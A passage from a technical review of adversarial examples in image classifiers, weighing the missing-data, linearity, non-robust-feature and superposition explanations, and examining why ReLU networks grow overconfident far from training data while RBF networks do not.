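These measurements start from photographs and look for the nearest error. Salvatore and colleagues started from noise and asked how much of the input space a network assigns to each class. They define the *perceptual manifold* of a class c as the set of all inputs to which the network gives that class with high confidence:

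{x in [0, 1]^D : p(c | x) > 0.9}

Here D is the number of input values. The set includes any cat photographs, noise images and adversarial examples that the network confidently labels "cat".

To sample from this set, they generate an image of uniform random noise and repeat two operations. First they change the image in the direction that raises the log-probability of "cat", and then they clip every value back to the range from 0 to 1. They stop when the probability passes 0.9. Repeating this from new noise gives up to a million samples, and they estimate the dimension of the resulting cloud in two ways:

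- The *participation ratio* starts from the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the cloud along its principal directions and equals (Σλ)² / Σλ². If ten directions have equal variance and the rest have none, it is 10. Directions with little variance barely change it.
- The two-nearest-neighbour estimate uses the same method as for the intrinsic dimension of photographs. In high dimensions a million samples are far too few, so these figures are lower bounds.

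The table gives the results for conventionally trained networks and for CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text.

| Model | Input values | Participation ratio, model | Participation ratio, real images | Two-neighbour estimate, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 WideResNet | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 | at least 500 |
| CLIP, small images | 3,072 | about 2,650 | 10 to 11 | at least 412 |
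| ImageNet ResNet-50 | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 | not measured |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 | at least 3,450 |

CLIP has no fixed list of classes, so Salvatore and colleagues defined each set as the images that score at least 0.6 for similarity to a phrase such as "a photo of a bedroom". Real photographs usually score only about 0.3 against such simple phrases, and white noise scores about 0.25, so the sets probably contain few ordinary photographs, if any. All the samples looked like noise, and a phrase of random letters gave about the same dimension as the meaningful phrases.

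Salvatore and colleagues call the gap between the model's figures and those for real images "exponential misalignment", because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. On this view, adversarial examples exist because each class's set fills so much of the space that every image is close to the sets of all classes.

### What the dimension estimates measure

In the strict mathematical sense, all these sets have the same dimension, however fragile or robust the network is. A network's output changes continuously with its input, so if it gives an image a 91% probability of being a cat, it also gives more than 90% to every image close enough to that one. The set of images above 90% therefore extends a little way in all 3,072 directions around each of its points.

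People, too, can still recognise a cat in a photograph after a faint change to any combination of pixels. The figure of 10 for real images describes only the cat photographs in a dataset, which are a small part of what a person would confidently call a cat. The table therefore compares everything that a model accepts with a selection of what people accept, so some of the gap would remain even for a model that agreed with people on every image.

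The participation ratio measures how evenly samples spread over the available directions, not how much volume they fill. The largest ball that fits inside the space of CIFAR-10 images has equal variance in every direction, so its participation ratio is 3,072, but it fills less than one part in 10^4390 of the space.

That spread depends heavily on where the sampling starts. Uniform noise already varies equally in every direction. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, show that a limited number of samples lowers the participation ratio, approximately according to the rule

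1/(measured ratio) ≈ 1/(number of samples) + 1/(true ratio)

when every input value is observed. By this rule, a million images of pure noise would give about 3,063 for CIFAR-10 and 130,800 for ImageNet. Those are almost exactly the figures for the two conventional classifiers. The variances of the CIFAR-10 samples also cluster around 0.1, and uniform noise has a variance of 1/12, or 0.083, in every direction. The samples apparently kept the spread of the noise they started from.

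It is still striking that a tiny change to almost any noise image is enough to make a conventional network confident that it shows a cat or a truck. But the high dimension adds little to this finding. If the search started from single-colour images, which vary in only three numbers, and again needed only tiny changes, the samples would have a very low participation ratio, even though the network and the set were the same.

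An earlier method starts from a training image of another class instead of noise. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (2022), Fort, Cubuk and colleagues chose a random flat slice of the input space through such an image and searched only within that slice for an image that the network would assign to the target class. Two flat subspaces generally meet if their dimensions add up to at least D, the dimension of the input space. The dimension of the smallest slice that reliably reaches the target class therefore estimates the codimension of the set of images assigned to that class. For a conventional CIFAR-10 network, slices of fewer than 72 dimensions were enough for every class, which puts the dimension of each set above 3,000.

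So the high estimates for conventional networks don't depend on starting from noise, but they do depend on the distance between the starting image and the set. The theorem behind the slicing method is about how large the set appears from the starting image, and a nearby set appears larger than a distant one of the same shape.

### Robust networks have smaller estimates

Salvatore and colleagues predicted that networks with lower-dimensional sets would be harder to attack and that random images would lie further from those sets. They tested 18 CIFAR-10 networks, most of them adversarially trained, from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust accuracy. The participation ratio and the two-neighbour estimate both fell as robust accuracy rose, to about 250 and 150 respectively for the most robust networks. ImageNet networks showed a similar trend.

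The squared L2 distance between the starting noise and the point where the search ended rose from near zero for the sets with the highest dimension to about 600 for those with the lowest. The average squared distance between two random noise images is 512. When Salvatore and colleagues started from photographs of other classes and searched for "truck", the distances were only slightly shorter, and the networks ranked in much the same order. The test with photographs matters because noise images are too far from photographs for results on noise alone to be much evidence about attacks on photographs.

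The two correlations are not independent evidence, though, because both come from the same searches. A search that ends close to where it began gives a small distance and samples that keep the full spread of the noise, while one that has to go far gives a large distance and samples that may have become more alike. A network that is hard to push from noise to "cat" will therefore tend to show both a large distance and a low participation ratio, whatever the overall shape of its set.

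The fixed 90% threshold also affects the networks differently. Conventional networks often give at least 95% confidence to the test images they classify correctly, but robust ones give only 60% to 70%. A search that continues to 90% on a robust network therefore goes well beyond the network's usual confidence on real photographs. This may explain some of the extra distance and the lower spread.

Adversarial training could also be a common cause. It makes a network's answers more stable under small changes, which could separately raise robust accuracy and lower the participation ratio. None of the 18 networks was trained to have low-dimensional sets. A direct test would reduce the dimension by some means other than adversarial training and check whether robust accuracy rises.

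The relationship is also loose within a single network. One network with a robust accuracy of 43% had a participation ratio of 1,397 for dogs and 3,016 for frogs, and the frog figure is close to that of a network with no robustness at all. Fort and colleagues found the opposite trend in their own collection of networks: those with higher-dimensional sets were more robust to random noise and to image corruptions such as those in CIFAR-10-C, a standard test set. The two findings can both be true, because resistance to random noise is different from resistance to an attacker. Together, though, they show that lower dimension does not always mean a more reliable network.

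The samples themselves are stronger evidence. Most still look like noise, even for robust networks. But in a network with a robust accuracy of 71%, the samples for horse, dog and deer were recognisable. These classes had the lowest participation ratios in that network, between 80 and 140. Even so, the main directions of variation in the robust networks' samples matched those of real photographs only slightly better than chance.

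### How near is near enough?

To connect dimension with distance, Salvatore and colleagues analysed a simplified case. The set is a filled ellipsoid of dimension d, centred on a random point in the cube of possible images, and x is another random point. The expected squared distance from x to the ellipsoid is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. Each coordinate of the difference between two random points has variance 1/6. The D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent therefore contribute 1/6 each, which gives the first term. In the other d directions, x is typically √(d/6) from the centre, and the second term is whatever part of that distance lies beyond the ellipsoid, treated as a ball of radius R.

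For CIFAR-10, Salvatore and colleagues report that the squared distance falls from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 when d reaches 3,072. The formula gives about 11 instead of 50, because √(3,072/6) is 22.6 and their radii, drawn uniformly between 6 and 30, make R about 19.3. Solving directly for the nearest point on such an ellipsoid gives about 52, so their simulation looks right, and the formula's error comes from replacing the ellipsoid with a ball.

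An attack with a budget of 8/255 can move an image a squared L2 distance of at most 3,072 × (8/255)², or about 3. Even the full-dimensional ellipsoid is well beyond that, at a squared distance of about 50. This is an L2 distance of about 7, while an attack on a conventional network usually needs only about 0.3. In this model, high dimension brings the set much closer to real images, but not close enough to produce adversarial examples.

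For robust networks, the model errs in the other direction and predicts too much robustness. Its first term alone exceeds 3 once d falls below about 3,054, so if a network's sets had a dimension of 250, they should lie at a squared distance of at least 470, far out of an attacker's reach. Yet the network with 71% robust accuracy still misclassifies 29% of test images under attack. Part of the reason is that an attacker only has to make a wrong class the most probable one, which takes much less than 90% confidence. The model also places its ellipsoid at random, whereas a trained network has to fit its boundaries between photographs of different classes, and an attacker only has to move a photograph across the nearest boundary.

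## Do adversarial examples really lie where data is missing?

Ordinary attacks move images off the data manifold, but so does almost any small change to an image. To show that missing data makes networks vulnerable, researchers need evidence that other explanations fit less well. Experiments on artificial datasets with a known manifold provide some of this evidence. The strongest evidence against the missing-data explanation comes from an experiment in which a network learned to classify photographs from images with deliberately wrong labels.

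### Attacks on a known manifold

The exact manifold of photographs is unknown, so Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, built a dataset whose manifold is known. Their FONTS dataset contains the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, and a program randomly shifts, shears, scales and rotates the letters. For any adversarial example, they could search these settings for the closest valid image. For real datasets, including EMNIST, which extends MNIST to handwritten letters, they approximated the manifold around an image by the flat space through its 50 nearest neighbours.

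Stutz and colleagues attacked small convolutional networks using PGD with an L-infinity budget of 0.3. On FONTS, the closest valid image to an adversarial example was almost always the original test image, so the perturbation was nearly perpendicular to the manifold. The result was the same on EMNIST. They suggest this happens because a well-trained network has almost no loss anywhere on the manifold near a correctly classified image. The loss hardly changes along the manifold, so the gradient, which the attack follows, must point away from it.

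Random noise would have given a similar result, as in the tests by Shamir and colleagues. On average, less than 1% of the noise's squared length would lie along the six directions that the search on FONTS could vary, and about 6% along the 50 neighbours on EMNIST. The result confirms that attacks leave the manifold, but not that networks are especially weak off it.

In a more informative experiment, Stutz and colleagues trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images and attacked each network in two ways. The ordinary attack changed pixels, while the on-manifold attack changed the inputs to an image generator. For FONTS, these inputs were the shift, shear, scale and rotation. For the real datasets, they trained a separate generator on each class, so that the altered image should still belong to its original class. On-manifold adversarial examples were harder to find, and the changes in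 them looked meaningful, such as an 8 missing its tail. As the training set grew, test error fell and the on-manifold attack succeeded less often, but the ordinary attack's success rate barely changed.

This is what we'd expect if more images fill the sampling gaps but not the space around the manifold. It doesn't rule out other causes, though. If networks rely on a fragile pattern that really predicts the class, more images won't remove that either.

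Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary generalisation errors. This is partly true by definition, since a valid image that a network misclassifies is an error however someone found it. In their experiments, the on-manifold attack's success rate also followed the test error on every dataset they tried, though less closely on Fashion-MNIST, where the generated images were less like the network's real errors.

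### Errors on the data itself

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained networks to tell apart two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. After training on 50 million random points, a ReLU network with two hidden layers made no errors on 20 million new ones. They attacked it with PGD, rescaling the point after each step to its original distance from the centre so that it stayed on its own sphere. The attack still found errors. On the inner sphere, these errors were on average only 0.18 away from a random starting point, while the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart.

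Gilmer and colleagues proved that this is close to unavoidable for any classifier that makes errors at all. If a classifier gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% allows an average distance of 0.10, and an error rate of one in 10 million still allows only 0.23. The errors are furthest from everything else when they form a single cap around one pole. But nearly all the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to the equator, whichever pole one picks, so a cap with 1% of the surface reaches almost to the equator.

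These errors are on the manifold but still in places without data, because even 50 million points leave a 499-dimensional surface almost empty. Results from a simpler network that squares its hidden units' inputs support this reading. It learned the task perfectly with unlimited data. When it was trained on a million examples, its estimated error rate was 10^-11 or lower, but its decision boundary still crossed one of the spheres along more than half of its 500 axes.

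Khoury and Hadfield-Menell attribute much of the problem to high codimension. This dataset cannot test that explanation, because each sphere has 499 dimensions in a 500-dimensional space, a codimension of only 1. Photographs have perhaps 20 intrinsic dimensions and a codimension above 3,000. The theorem is also much weaker in low dimensions. With n = 20, an error rate of 1% would allow an average distance to the nearest error of about half the radius. Gilmer and colleagues found no errors when they trained the ReLU network on spheres with fewer than 100 dimensions. Their result shows that adversarial examples do not have to lie off the data manifold, but it probably doesn't explain the tiny perturbations that work on photographs.

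### Detecting adversarial examples by density

If adversarial examples lie away from the data, a model of where the data lies should be able to detect them. There is some evidence for this. Stutz and colleagues cite work by Song and colleagues, who found that adversarial examples have low probability under the data distribution. *GradID* (Razmjoo, Sharifian and Bagheri Shouraki, 2025) reports that Ma and colleagues found adversarial examples to have a higher local intrinsic dimension than natural inputs in a network's hidden layers. If the data lies on a thin manifold, perturbations that push inputs off it in many different directions would produce this effect.

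Detectors of this kind failed against attackers who knew about them and designed attacks to evade them. Low density is therefore typical of adversarial examples from ordinary attacks, but attackers can also find examples without the signs these detectors relied on.

Newer detectors again have high reported success rates. Razmjoo and colleagues detected more than 92% of adversarial examples on CIFAR-10, including those from AutoAttack, a strong standard set of attacks. But these attacks target only the classifier and are not designed to evade a detector. The method also measures the intrinsic dimension of the loss gradients with respect to the network's weights, so it gives little direct evidence about where the inputs lie.

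### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014 that adversarial examples come from networks behaving too much like linear functions. A linear unit with weights w computes w · x, and a perturbation δ changes this by w · δ. If each input can change by at most ε (an L-infinity constraint), the attacker increases the output most by moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. With n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, the output increases by εmn.

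For CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, an attack can change a linear model's output by about 96 times the average absolute weight. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If the weights are all of similar size, random changes typically shift the output by only 1.7 times the average, or 1/55 as much. This is a simple explanation for why networks tolerate noise but not attacks. The best evidence that it applies to deep networks is that a single step along the sign of the gradient often fools them.

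Tanay and Griffin object that w · x also grows with the number of inputs, so the relative effect of the perturbation need not grow. They trained linear classifiers to distinguish 3s from 7s in MNIST, at the original 28 by 28 pixels and enlarged to 200 by 200. Both had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling either one on 99% of the test digits took a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel, although the larger images have 51 times as many pixels.

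They also constructed a linear problem with no adversarial examples. The left half of each image is random noise, and the right half is solid black or solid white. The trained classifier ignores the left half, so to reach the boundary an attacker has to turn the right half grey, which anyone can see.

The objection works because enlarging a digit also enlarges the useful signal. When Haldar and colleagues added blank borders to MNIST digits, which adds inputs but no signal, networks became easier to fool. So the number of inputs matters mainly when many of them carry little information, which brings the linear explanation close to the one based on missing data. Linearity explains how many tiny changes add up to a large one, but not why a network has substantial weights in directions where the data barely varies.

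The direct experimental evidence that linearity causes adversarial examples is mixed. In *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2020) trained MNIST networks with different amounts of weight decay and attacked them with single gradient steps. Stronger weight decay clearly changed how confident the networks were under attack, but the accuracy curves crossed repeatedly. They conclude that linearity is related to high confidence in wrong answers, but not clearly to the wrong answers themselves. Weight decay is a crude way to test this because it shrinks the weights without making the network less linear.

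### Boundaries that tilt towards the data

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation starts from directions in which the data varies very little. A classifier's boundary can tilt along such a direction with almost no effect on accuracy, and may then pass very close to the data. In one of their examples, the variance in one direction is a millionth of that in another. Turning the boundary from 9° to 81° along the low-variance direction changes the labels of only 0.2% of the data but brings the boundary about six times closer to the centres of the classes.

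They trace the tilting to overfitting. To show this, they replaced 5% of the images in their black-and-white problem with pure noise, which no classifier can label reliably. With regularisation, which here penalises large weights, the boundary stayed within 3° of the one halfway between the class averages. Without it, the classifier used low-variance directions to fit every noise image, and its boundary tilted by 87°. The adversarial perturbations were then faint and noise-like, as they are for deep networks, even though this classifier was linear. On the MNIST digits, the tilt rose from 4° with the strongest regularisation to 83° with the weakest.

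This is close to the missing-data explanation, and it complements Melamed and colleagues' theorem. The leftover random weights in that theorem lie in directions where the data doesn't vary at all. Tanay and Griffin's classifiers never tilted along those directions, because doing so doesn't help fit any example. They tilted along directions where the data varied a little, and they could use that variation to fit examples.

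Tilting may also explain why training against stronger attacks brings a network's adversarial examples closer to the image manifold, an effect that Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019) report in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*. They conjecture that adversarial training removes the tilt along low-variance directions, so the gradient no longer points off the manifold.

Overfitting is less clearly the cause of adversarial examples in deep networks. If perturbations only exploited chance patterns in one training set, they shouldn't contain anything useful for classifying new images, but the wrong-label experiment shows that they do.

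### Could any classifier avoid them?

A third possibility is that high-dimensional geometry makes adversarial examples unavoidable, as it nearly does on Gilmer and colleagues' spheres. In that case, no extra data or better training would remove them. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, extended the argument to images, treated as points in a cube with sides of length 1. Consider a class to which the classifier assigns no more than half of the cube. Let U be the highest density of that class's images anywhere in the cube, where an even spread has a density of 1. Then, with probability at least

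1 − U · e^(−2πε²)/(2πε)

the classifier either gets a random image of that class wrong or has an adversarial example within an L2 distance of ε.

If the images were evenly spread, an L2 budget of 1.74 would be enough to fool any classifier on almost every image of the class. But photographs are highly concentrated. If every pixel value in a cat photograph could vary freely over half its range, U would be 2^3072, and the theorem would guarantee adversarial examples only beyond a distance of about 18, ten times the budget. Real cat photographs are far more concentrated than this, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours.

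Shafahi and colleagues recognise this way around the theorem, and note that U is infinite if images lie exactly on a low-dimensional manifold. They reply that one can thicken the manifold with a little random noise and then apply the theorem. However, noise small enough to be invisible leaves the data nearly as concentrated as before. They also acknowledge that a classifier could get around the theorem by answering "don't know" over most of the cube, although an attacker could then push images into that region. Compressing the images to fewer dimensions might also help, they note, or adversarial examples might exist but be too hard to compute. They mention a related analysis by Fawzi and colleagues, who assume that a generator produces the images from normally distributed random inputs.

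The theorems cover every possible classifier, including people. People still label photographs correctly after changes of 8/255, so a classifier for ordinary photographs that is robust to changes of that size exists. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) make a similar argument about machines in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, where they point out that researchers can train reasonably robust networks on standard datasets, so geometry alone can't explain why ordinary networks have almost no robustness.

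Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. They proved that doubling the width and height exactly doubles the L2 distance at which the best possible classifier fails. Adversarially trained networks followed this rule, but conventionally trained networks became much easier to fool as the images grew. This points to a problem with training, as the missing-data explanation predicts.

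They also compared CIFAR-10 with MNIST digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels. Both datasets have almost the same number of inputs (3,072 and 3,136) and low intrinsic dimensions, so their codimensions are similar. Yet CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training, so codimension can't be the only factor. Shafahi and colleagues attribute the difference to the greater complexity of CIFAR-10 images, though it may also matter that the digits are mostly pure black and white, which puts the classes further apart.

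### Patterns that predict the class but break easily

Ilyas and colleagues argue that adversarial examples come from the data networks are trained on rather than from missing data. They call any function of the image a feature. A feature is useful if its value correlates with the correct label, and *non-robust* if an attacker can reverse that correlation within the budget. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, including faint patterns that people don't notice, so an attacker can fool the network by changing only those patterns.

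They tested this with deliberately wrong labels. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they chose a different class as the target and perturbed the image, by an L2 distance of at most 0.5, until a conventionally trained network classified it as the target. They then gave the image the target label, so a slightly altered photograph of a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. They did the same for a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, allowing larger perturbations.

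| Training data | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, target chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, target always the next class in the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the last row, every dog in the training set has the label of the next class, so a network that learns what dogs look like will get every dog in the test set wrong. It should score close to zero on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%. The new network scored 43.7%, so it must have learned something from the perturbations that also applies to ordinary photographs. When Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network instead, the score fell to 5.8%.

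In a second experiment, they built training images to contain mainly the features that an adversarially trained network uses. For each one, they started from an unrelated photograph and adjusted it until that network's last hidden layer responded as it did to the original image. Ordinary training on these images gave 85.4% accuracy and 48.2% robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.25, compared with 4.5% robust accuracy from training on the original images. The training data clearly affects robustness, but this experiment is harder to interpret because each new image keeps traces of an unrelated photograph, so the new dataset also covers the input space differently.

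*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* explains the wrong-label experiment geometrically. Suppose the original network's boundary passes just below the cats and just above the dogs, and the network labels everything above the boundary "cat". The attack moves cats down through the boundary, where they are labelled "dog", and dogs up through it, where they are labelled "cat". A new network trained on these images has to put its boundary above the lowered cats and below the raised dogs. If it bends its boundary about halfway back towards the original sheet of images, the boundary again passes just below the original cats and just above the original dogs, so the new network labels both correctly.

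This shows that the result is possible even if the perturbations contain nothing that occurs in real photographs. But the result depends on the boundary bending back by the right amount. A flat boundary along the original sheet would separate the new training images by a wider margin, but would classify ordinary photographs no better than chance. A vertical wall between the cats and the dogs would also fit the new labels, but would get every ordinary photograph wrong. Shamir and colleagues say that their answer doesn't necessarily contradict the explanation based on features, which needs fewer assumptions about the boundary's shape. I think the wrong-label experiment is good evidence that missing data is not the whole explanation.

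Non-robust features also don't explain every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that don't use them. Those perturbations did not transfer to other networks, and a new network could not learn to classify photographs from them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to flaws in one particular set of weights, a description that fits leftover random weights well.

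### Features that share neurons

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, look for the cause inside the network. Researchers who study networks' internal workings often assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of a layer's activations. A layer with n units has at most n perpendicular directions. Representing more than n features in such a layer is called *superposition*. The features' directions then can't all be perpendicular, so activating one feature slightly activates others.

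This causes little trouble on ordinary inputs, because only a few features are active at once and the network can learn to suppress weak signals. But an attacker can slightly activate many overlapping features, chosen so that they all push one target feature in the same direction. Each contribution is tiny, but the total can be large, and the errors can build up from layer to layer.

Gorton and Lewis tested this in small networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. They controlled the amount of superposition by changing how often each feature was active, since networks pack in more features when each is rarely active. Vulnerability generally rose with superposition but dipped when features paired up in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced superposition. In one comparison, the adversarially trained network had half the average overlap between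 features of the conventional one.

The evidence from image classifiers is weaker, because nobody can directly measure or control superposition in them. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activity as a combination of a few features. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of ResNet-18 networks more accurately when the networks had been adversarially trained, which suggests less superposition. But adversarial training may also simplify a network's activity in other ways. Gorton and Lewis also found that adversarial images activated about 351 features in the final stage of the network, compared with 126 for clean images.

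Superposition is compatible with the missing-data explanation. Training only penalises interference between features that are active together in the data, so it does little to control combinations that never occur there, and an attacker can use those combinations. To explain the wrong-label experiment, Gorton and Lewis propose that the perturbations contain mixtures of useful features.

### Observations that would separate the explanations

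The missing-data and non-robust-feature explanations conflict most sharply, and unaltered photographs could help settle the disagreement. Researchers could take the perturbation directions that fool a network and measure how much ordinary test images vary along them. If that variation predicts the images' classes, the network has learned a real pattern. If there is no variation, or it is unrelated to class, the data does not justify the network's sensitivity in that direction. The answer may well differ between perturbations. Researchers could check the results by training a new network on each kind of perturbation with wrong labels. Only perturbations that contain real patterns should teach it to classify ordinary photographs.

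If superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples, a wider network trained on the same data should be more robust, as long as its features have more room and overlap less. In Melamed and colleagues' theorem, by contrast, the network's sensitivity depends on the share of units that are active, not on the number of units. A test of the superposition account would have to confirm that features do overlap less in the wider network, because it might learn more features and pack them just as tightly.

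## Which architectures limit what a network can say far from its training data?

A ReLU classifier gives almost 100% confidence to one class if an input moves far enough from the training data, however the network was trained. Some other architectures give low-confidence predictions far from the data, and others limit how fast the output can change with the input anywhere. Only the limit on the rate of change guarantees robustness to small perturbations, because these keep an image close to the original.

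### Why ReLU networks become certain far away

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves the result for ReLU networks by following an input as it moves away from the origin. Each hidden unit is either on or off. As long as no unit switches, the whole network is a single linear formula that gives class k the score vₖ · x + aₖ. A network with N hidden units has at most 2^N on-off patterns, so these patterns divide the input space into finitely many regions, each with its own formula.

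Multiplying the input x by a growing factor s moves it along a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line cannot re-enter a region it has left. Since there are finitely many regions, the line eventually enters one and stays there. In that region the scores are s(vₖ · x) + aₖ, so as s grows, the class with the largest vₖ · x eventually outscores the others by an ever larger margin. The network converts scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their sum, so the probability of that class tends to 100%.

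For example, suppose there are ten classes and the leader's score exceeds each of the others by s. The leader's probability is then 1/(1 + 9e^(−s)), which is 23% at s = 1, 94% at s = 5 and 99.96% at s = 10.

The theorem requires that no two classes have identical weights in a region, which is almost always true of a trained network. It holds for every starting input except those where two classes tie exactly. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way to correct overconfidence, only makes the effect appear farther away. If the constant is 1,000, the input has to be moved 1,000 times as far to reach the same confidence.

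The distances can be short in practice. Hein and colleagues multiplied images of uniform noise by growing factors until a trained network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for MNIST and 8.1 for CIFAR-10. Most of the scaled images had values above the permitted maximum of 1, so Hein and colleagues also clipped the values to the permitted range. The CIFAR-10 network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the clipped images. At a factor of 8.1, clipping sets about 88% of the values to the maximum, so a typical clipped image is mostly white with coloured specks.

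The problem probably isn't limited to ReLU. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports an experiment with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. The network's output diverged on both sides of the data, even though GELU itself flattens out for very negative inputs.

### Units that respond only near stored points

A radial basis function (RBF) network behaves in the opposite way. It stores the training points x₁, x₂, …, and the score of class k is

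fₖ(x) = Σ αₖₗ · exp(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²)

where the sum runs over the stored points. Each term is largest at its own stored point and shrinks rapidly with distance, at a rate set by γ. Far from all the stored points, every score is close to zero, so the classes get nearly equal probabilities.

Hein and colleagues calculated how far is far enough. Let r be the distance to the nearest stored point, K the number of classes and τ the tolerance. For each pair of classes, add up the absolute differences between their weights, and let α be the largest of these totals. Every class has a probability within τ of 1/K if

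r² ≥ (1/γ) · ln(α / ln(1 + Kτ)).

With ten classes, a tolerance of 0.01, γ = 1 and α = 100, the inner logarithm is ln(1.1), or 0.095. Dividing 100 by this gives about 1,049, whose logarithm is 6.96, so r must be at least the square root of 6.96, or 2.6. Beyond that distance every class has a probability between 9% and 11%. Making the weights a hundred times larger raises the distance only to 3.4.

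This guarantee applies to real photographs as well as noise. Brightening a CIFAR-10 training image by 5% of the pixel range moves it an L2 distance of 2.8. Unless another stored image is nearby, a network with these settings would then assign all classes about the same probability. A smaller γ widens each unit's response, but it also extends the region in which the network can be confidently wrong. Hein and colleagues called it a very important open problem to find a class of neural networks with a similar guarantee.

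### Training for low confidence on noise

For images, Hein and colleagues proposed changing the training instead of the architecture. Half of each training batch consisted of ordinary images, and the other half was noise, which they made by shuffling the pixels of training images or drawing random values and then blurring the result. The loss penalised high confidence on the noise. A stronger version applied adversarial training to the noise: each step first searched within an L-infinity distance of 0.3 of every noise image for the point where the network was most confident, then penalised the confidence there.

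The table shows the average probability that their CIFAR-10 networks gave to the most likely class. CIFAR-100 is a similar collection of photographs with 100 other classes, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

| Images | Ordinary training | Noise added | Worst-case noise added |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| SVHN | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
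| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Worst-case noise | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| Adversarial examples | 100.0% | 100.0% | 63.3% |

With ten classes, 10% is the lowest possible confidence, so the stronger version almost eliminated confidence on noise and around it. Accuracy barely changed, with test error falling from 8.87% to 8.44% on CIFAR-10 and rising from 31.97% to 32.24% on CIFAR-100. But confidence on unfamiliar photographs from CIFAR-100 did not change, so what a network learns about noise does not necessarily carry over to inputs that resemble its training data.

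The network's confidence fell on adversarial examples even though it had never trained on any. But a randomly chosen test image received more confidence than a randomly chosen adversarial example only 51% of the time, so rejecting low-confidence inputs would work no better than guessing. The attack also allowed perturbations of up to 0.1 in the L-infinity norm, about three times the usual 8/255.

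The theorem also applies to networks that use the remedy. The median scaling factor needed for 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10 but stayed at 9.9 on CIFAR-100. Researchers still use the approach with other substitutes for unfamiliar inputs. *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) calls it widely adopted and lists corrupted images, mixtures of classes and unrelated datasets among the substitutes.

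### An extra class that takes over

In *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) added a "none of these" class to the last layer, designed to get the highest score far from the training data. The score of each ordinary class is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. The score of the extra class is a weighted sum of the squares of those outputs, with only positive weights. If a single output g contributes 5g to an ordinary class and 0.01g² to the extra class, its contribution to the extra class is larger once g passes 500.

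Rashid and colleagues proved that, with this class added, no ordinary class in any network can approach 100% probability as an input is scaled up. For ReLU networks, they proved that the extra class eventually becomes the most probable for almost every input. They also point out that networks with layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a layer to a standard size, already keep probabilities from approaching 100% because their scores stay bounded. Bounded scores can still give a probability of 99.9%.

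They trained the extra class on 300,000 unrelated images and tested it on uniform noise multiplied by 10,000, with each detector set to accept 95% of genuine test images. On CIFAR-10, their network accepted none of the scaled noise. A conventional network accepted all of it, as did a network trained only to have low confidence on the unrelated images. A network with an extra class but without the squares accepted 20% on average, which would also result from one complete failure in five runs.

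The squares made little difference on more realistic inputs. Averaged over six sets of unfamiliar images and noise, the conventional CIFAR-10 network accepted 51.1% of inputs, the network with squares 6.0% and the one with a plain extra class 5.7%. Most of the improvement over the conventional network therefore comes from training on unrelated images.

Accuracy fell from 94.9% to 93.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 77.3% to 71.9% on CIFAR-100. When Rashid and colleagues instead added the class to an already trained network and fine-tuned it briefly, accuracy was 94.5% and 76.8%. They left adversarial examples to future work.

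### Why low confidence far away does not protect images

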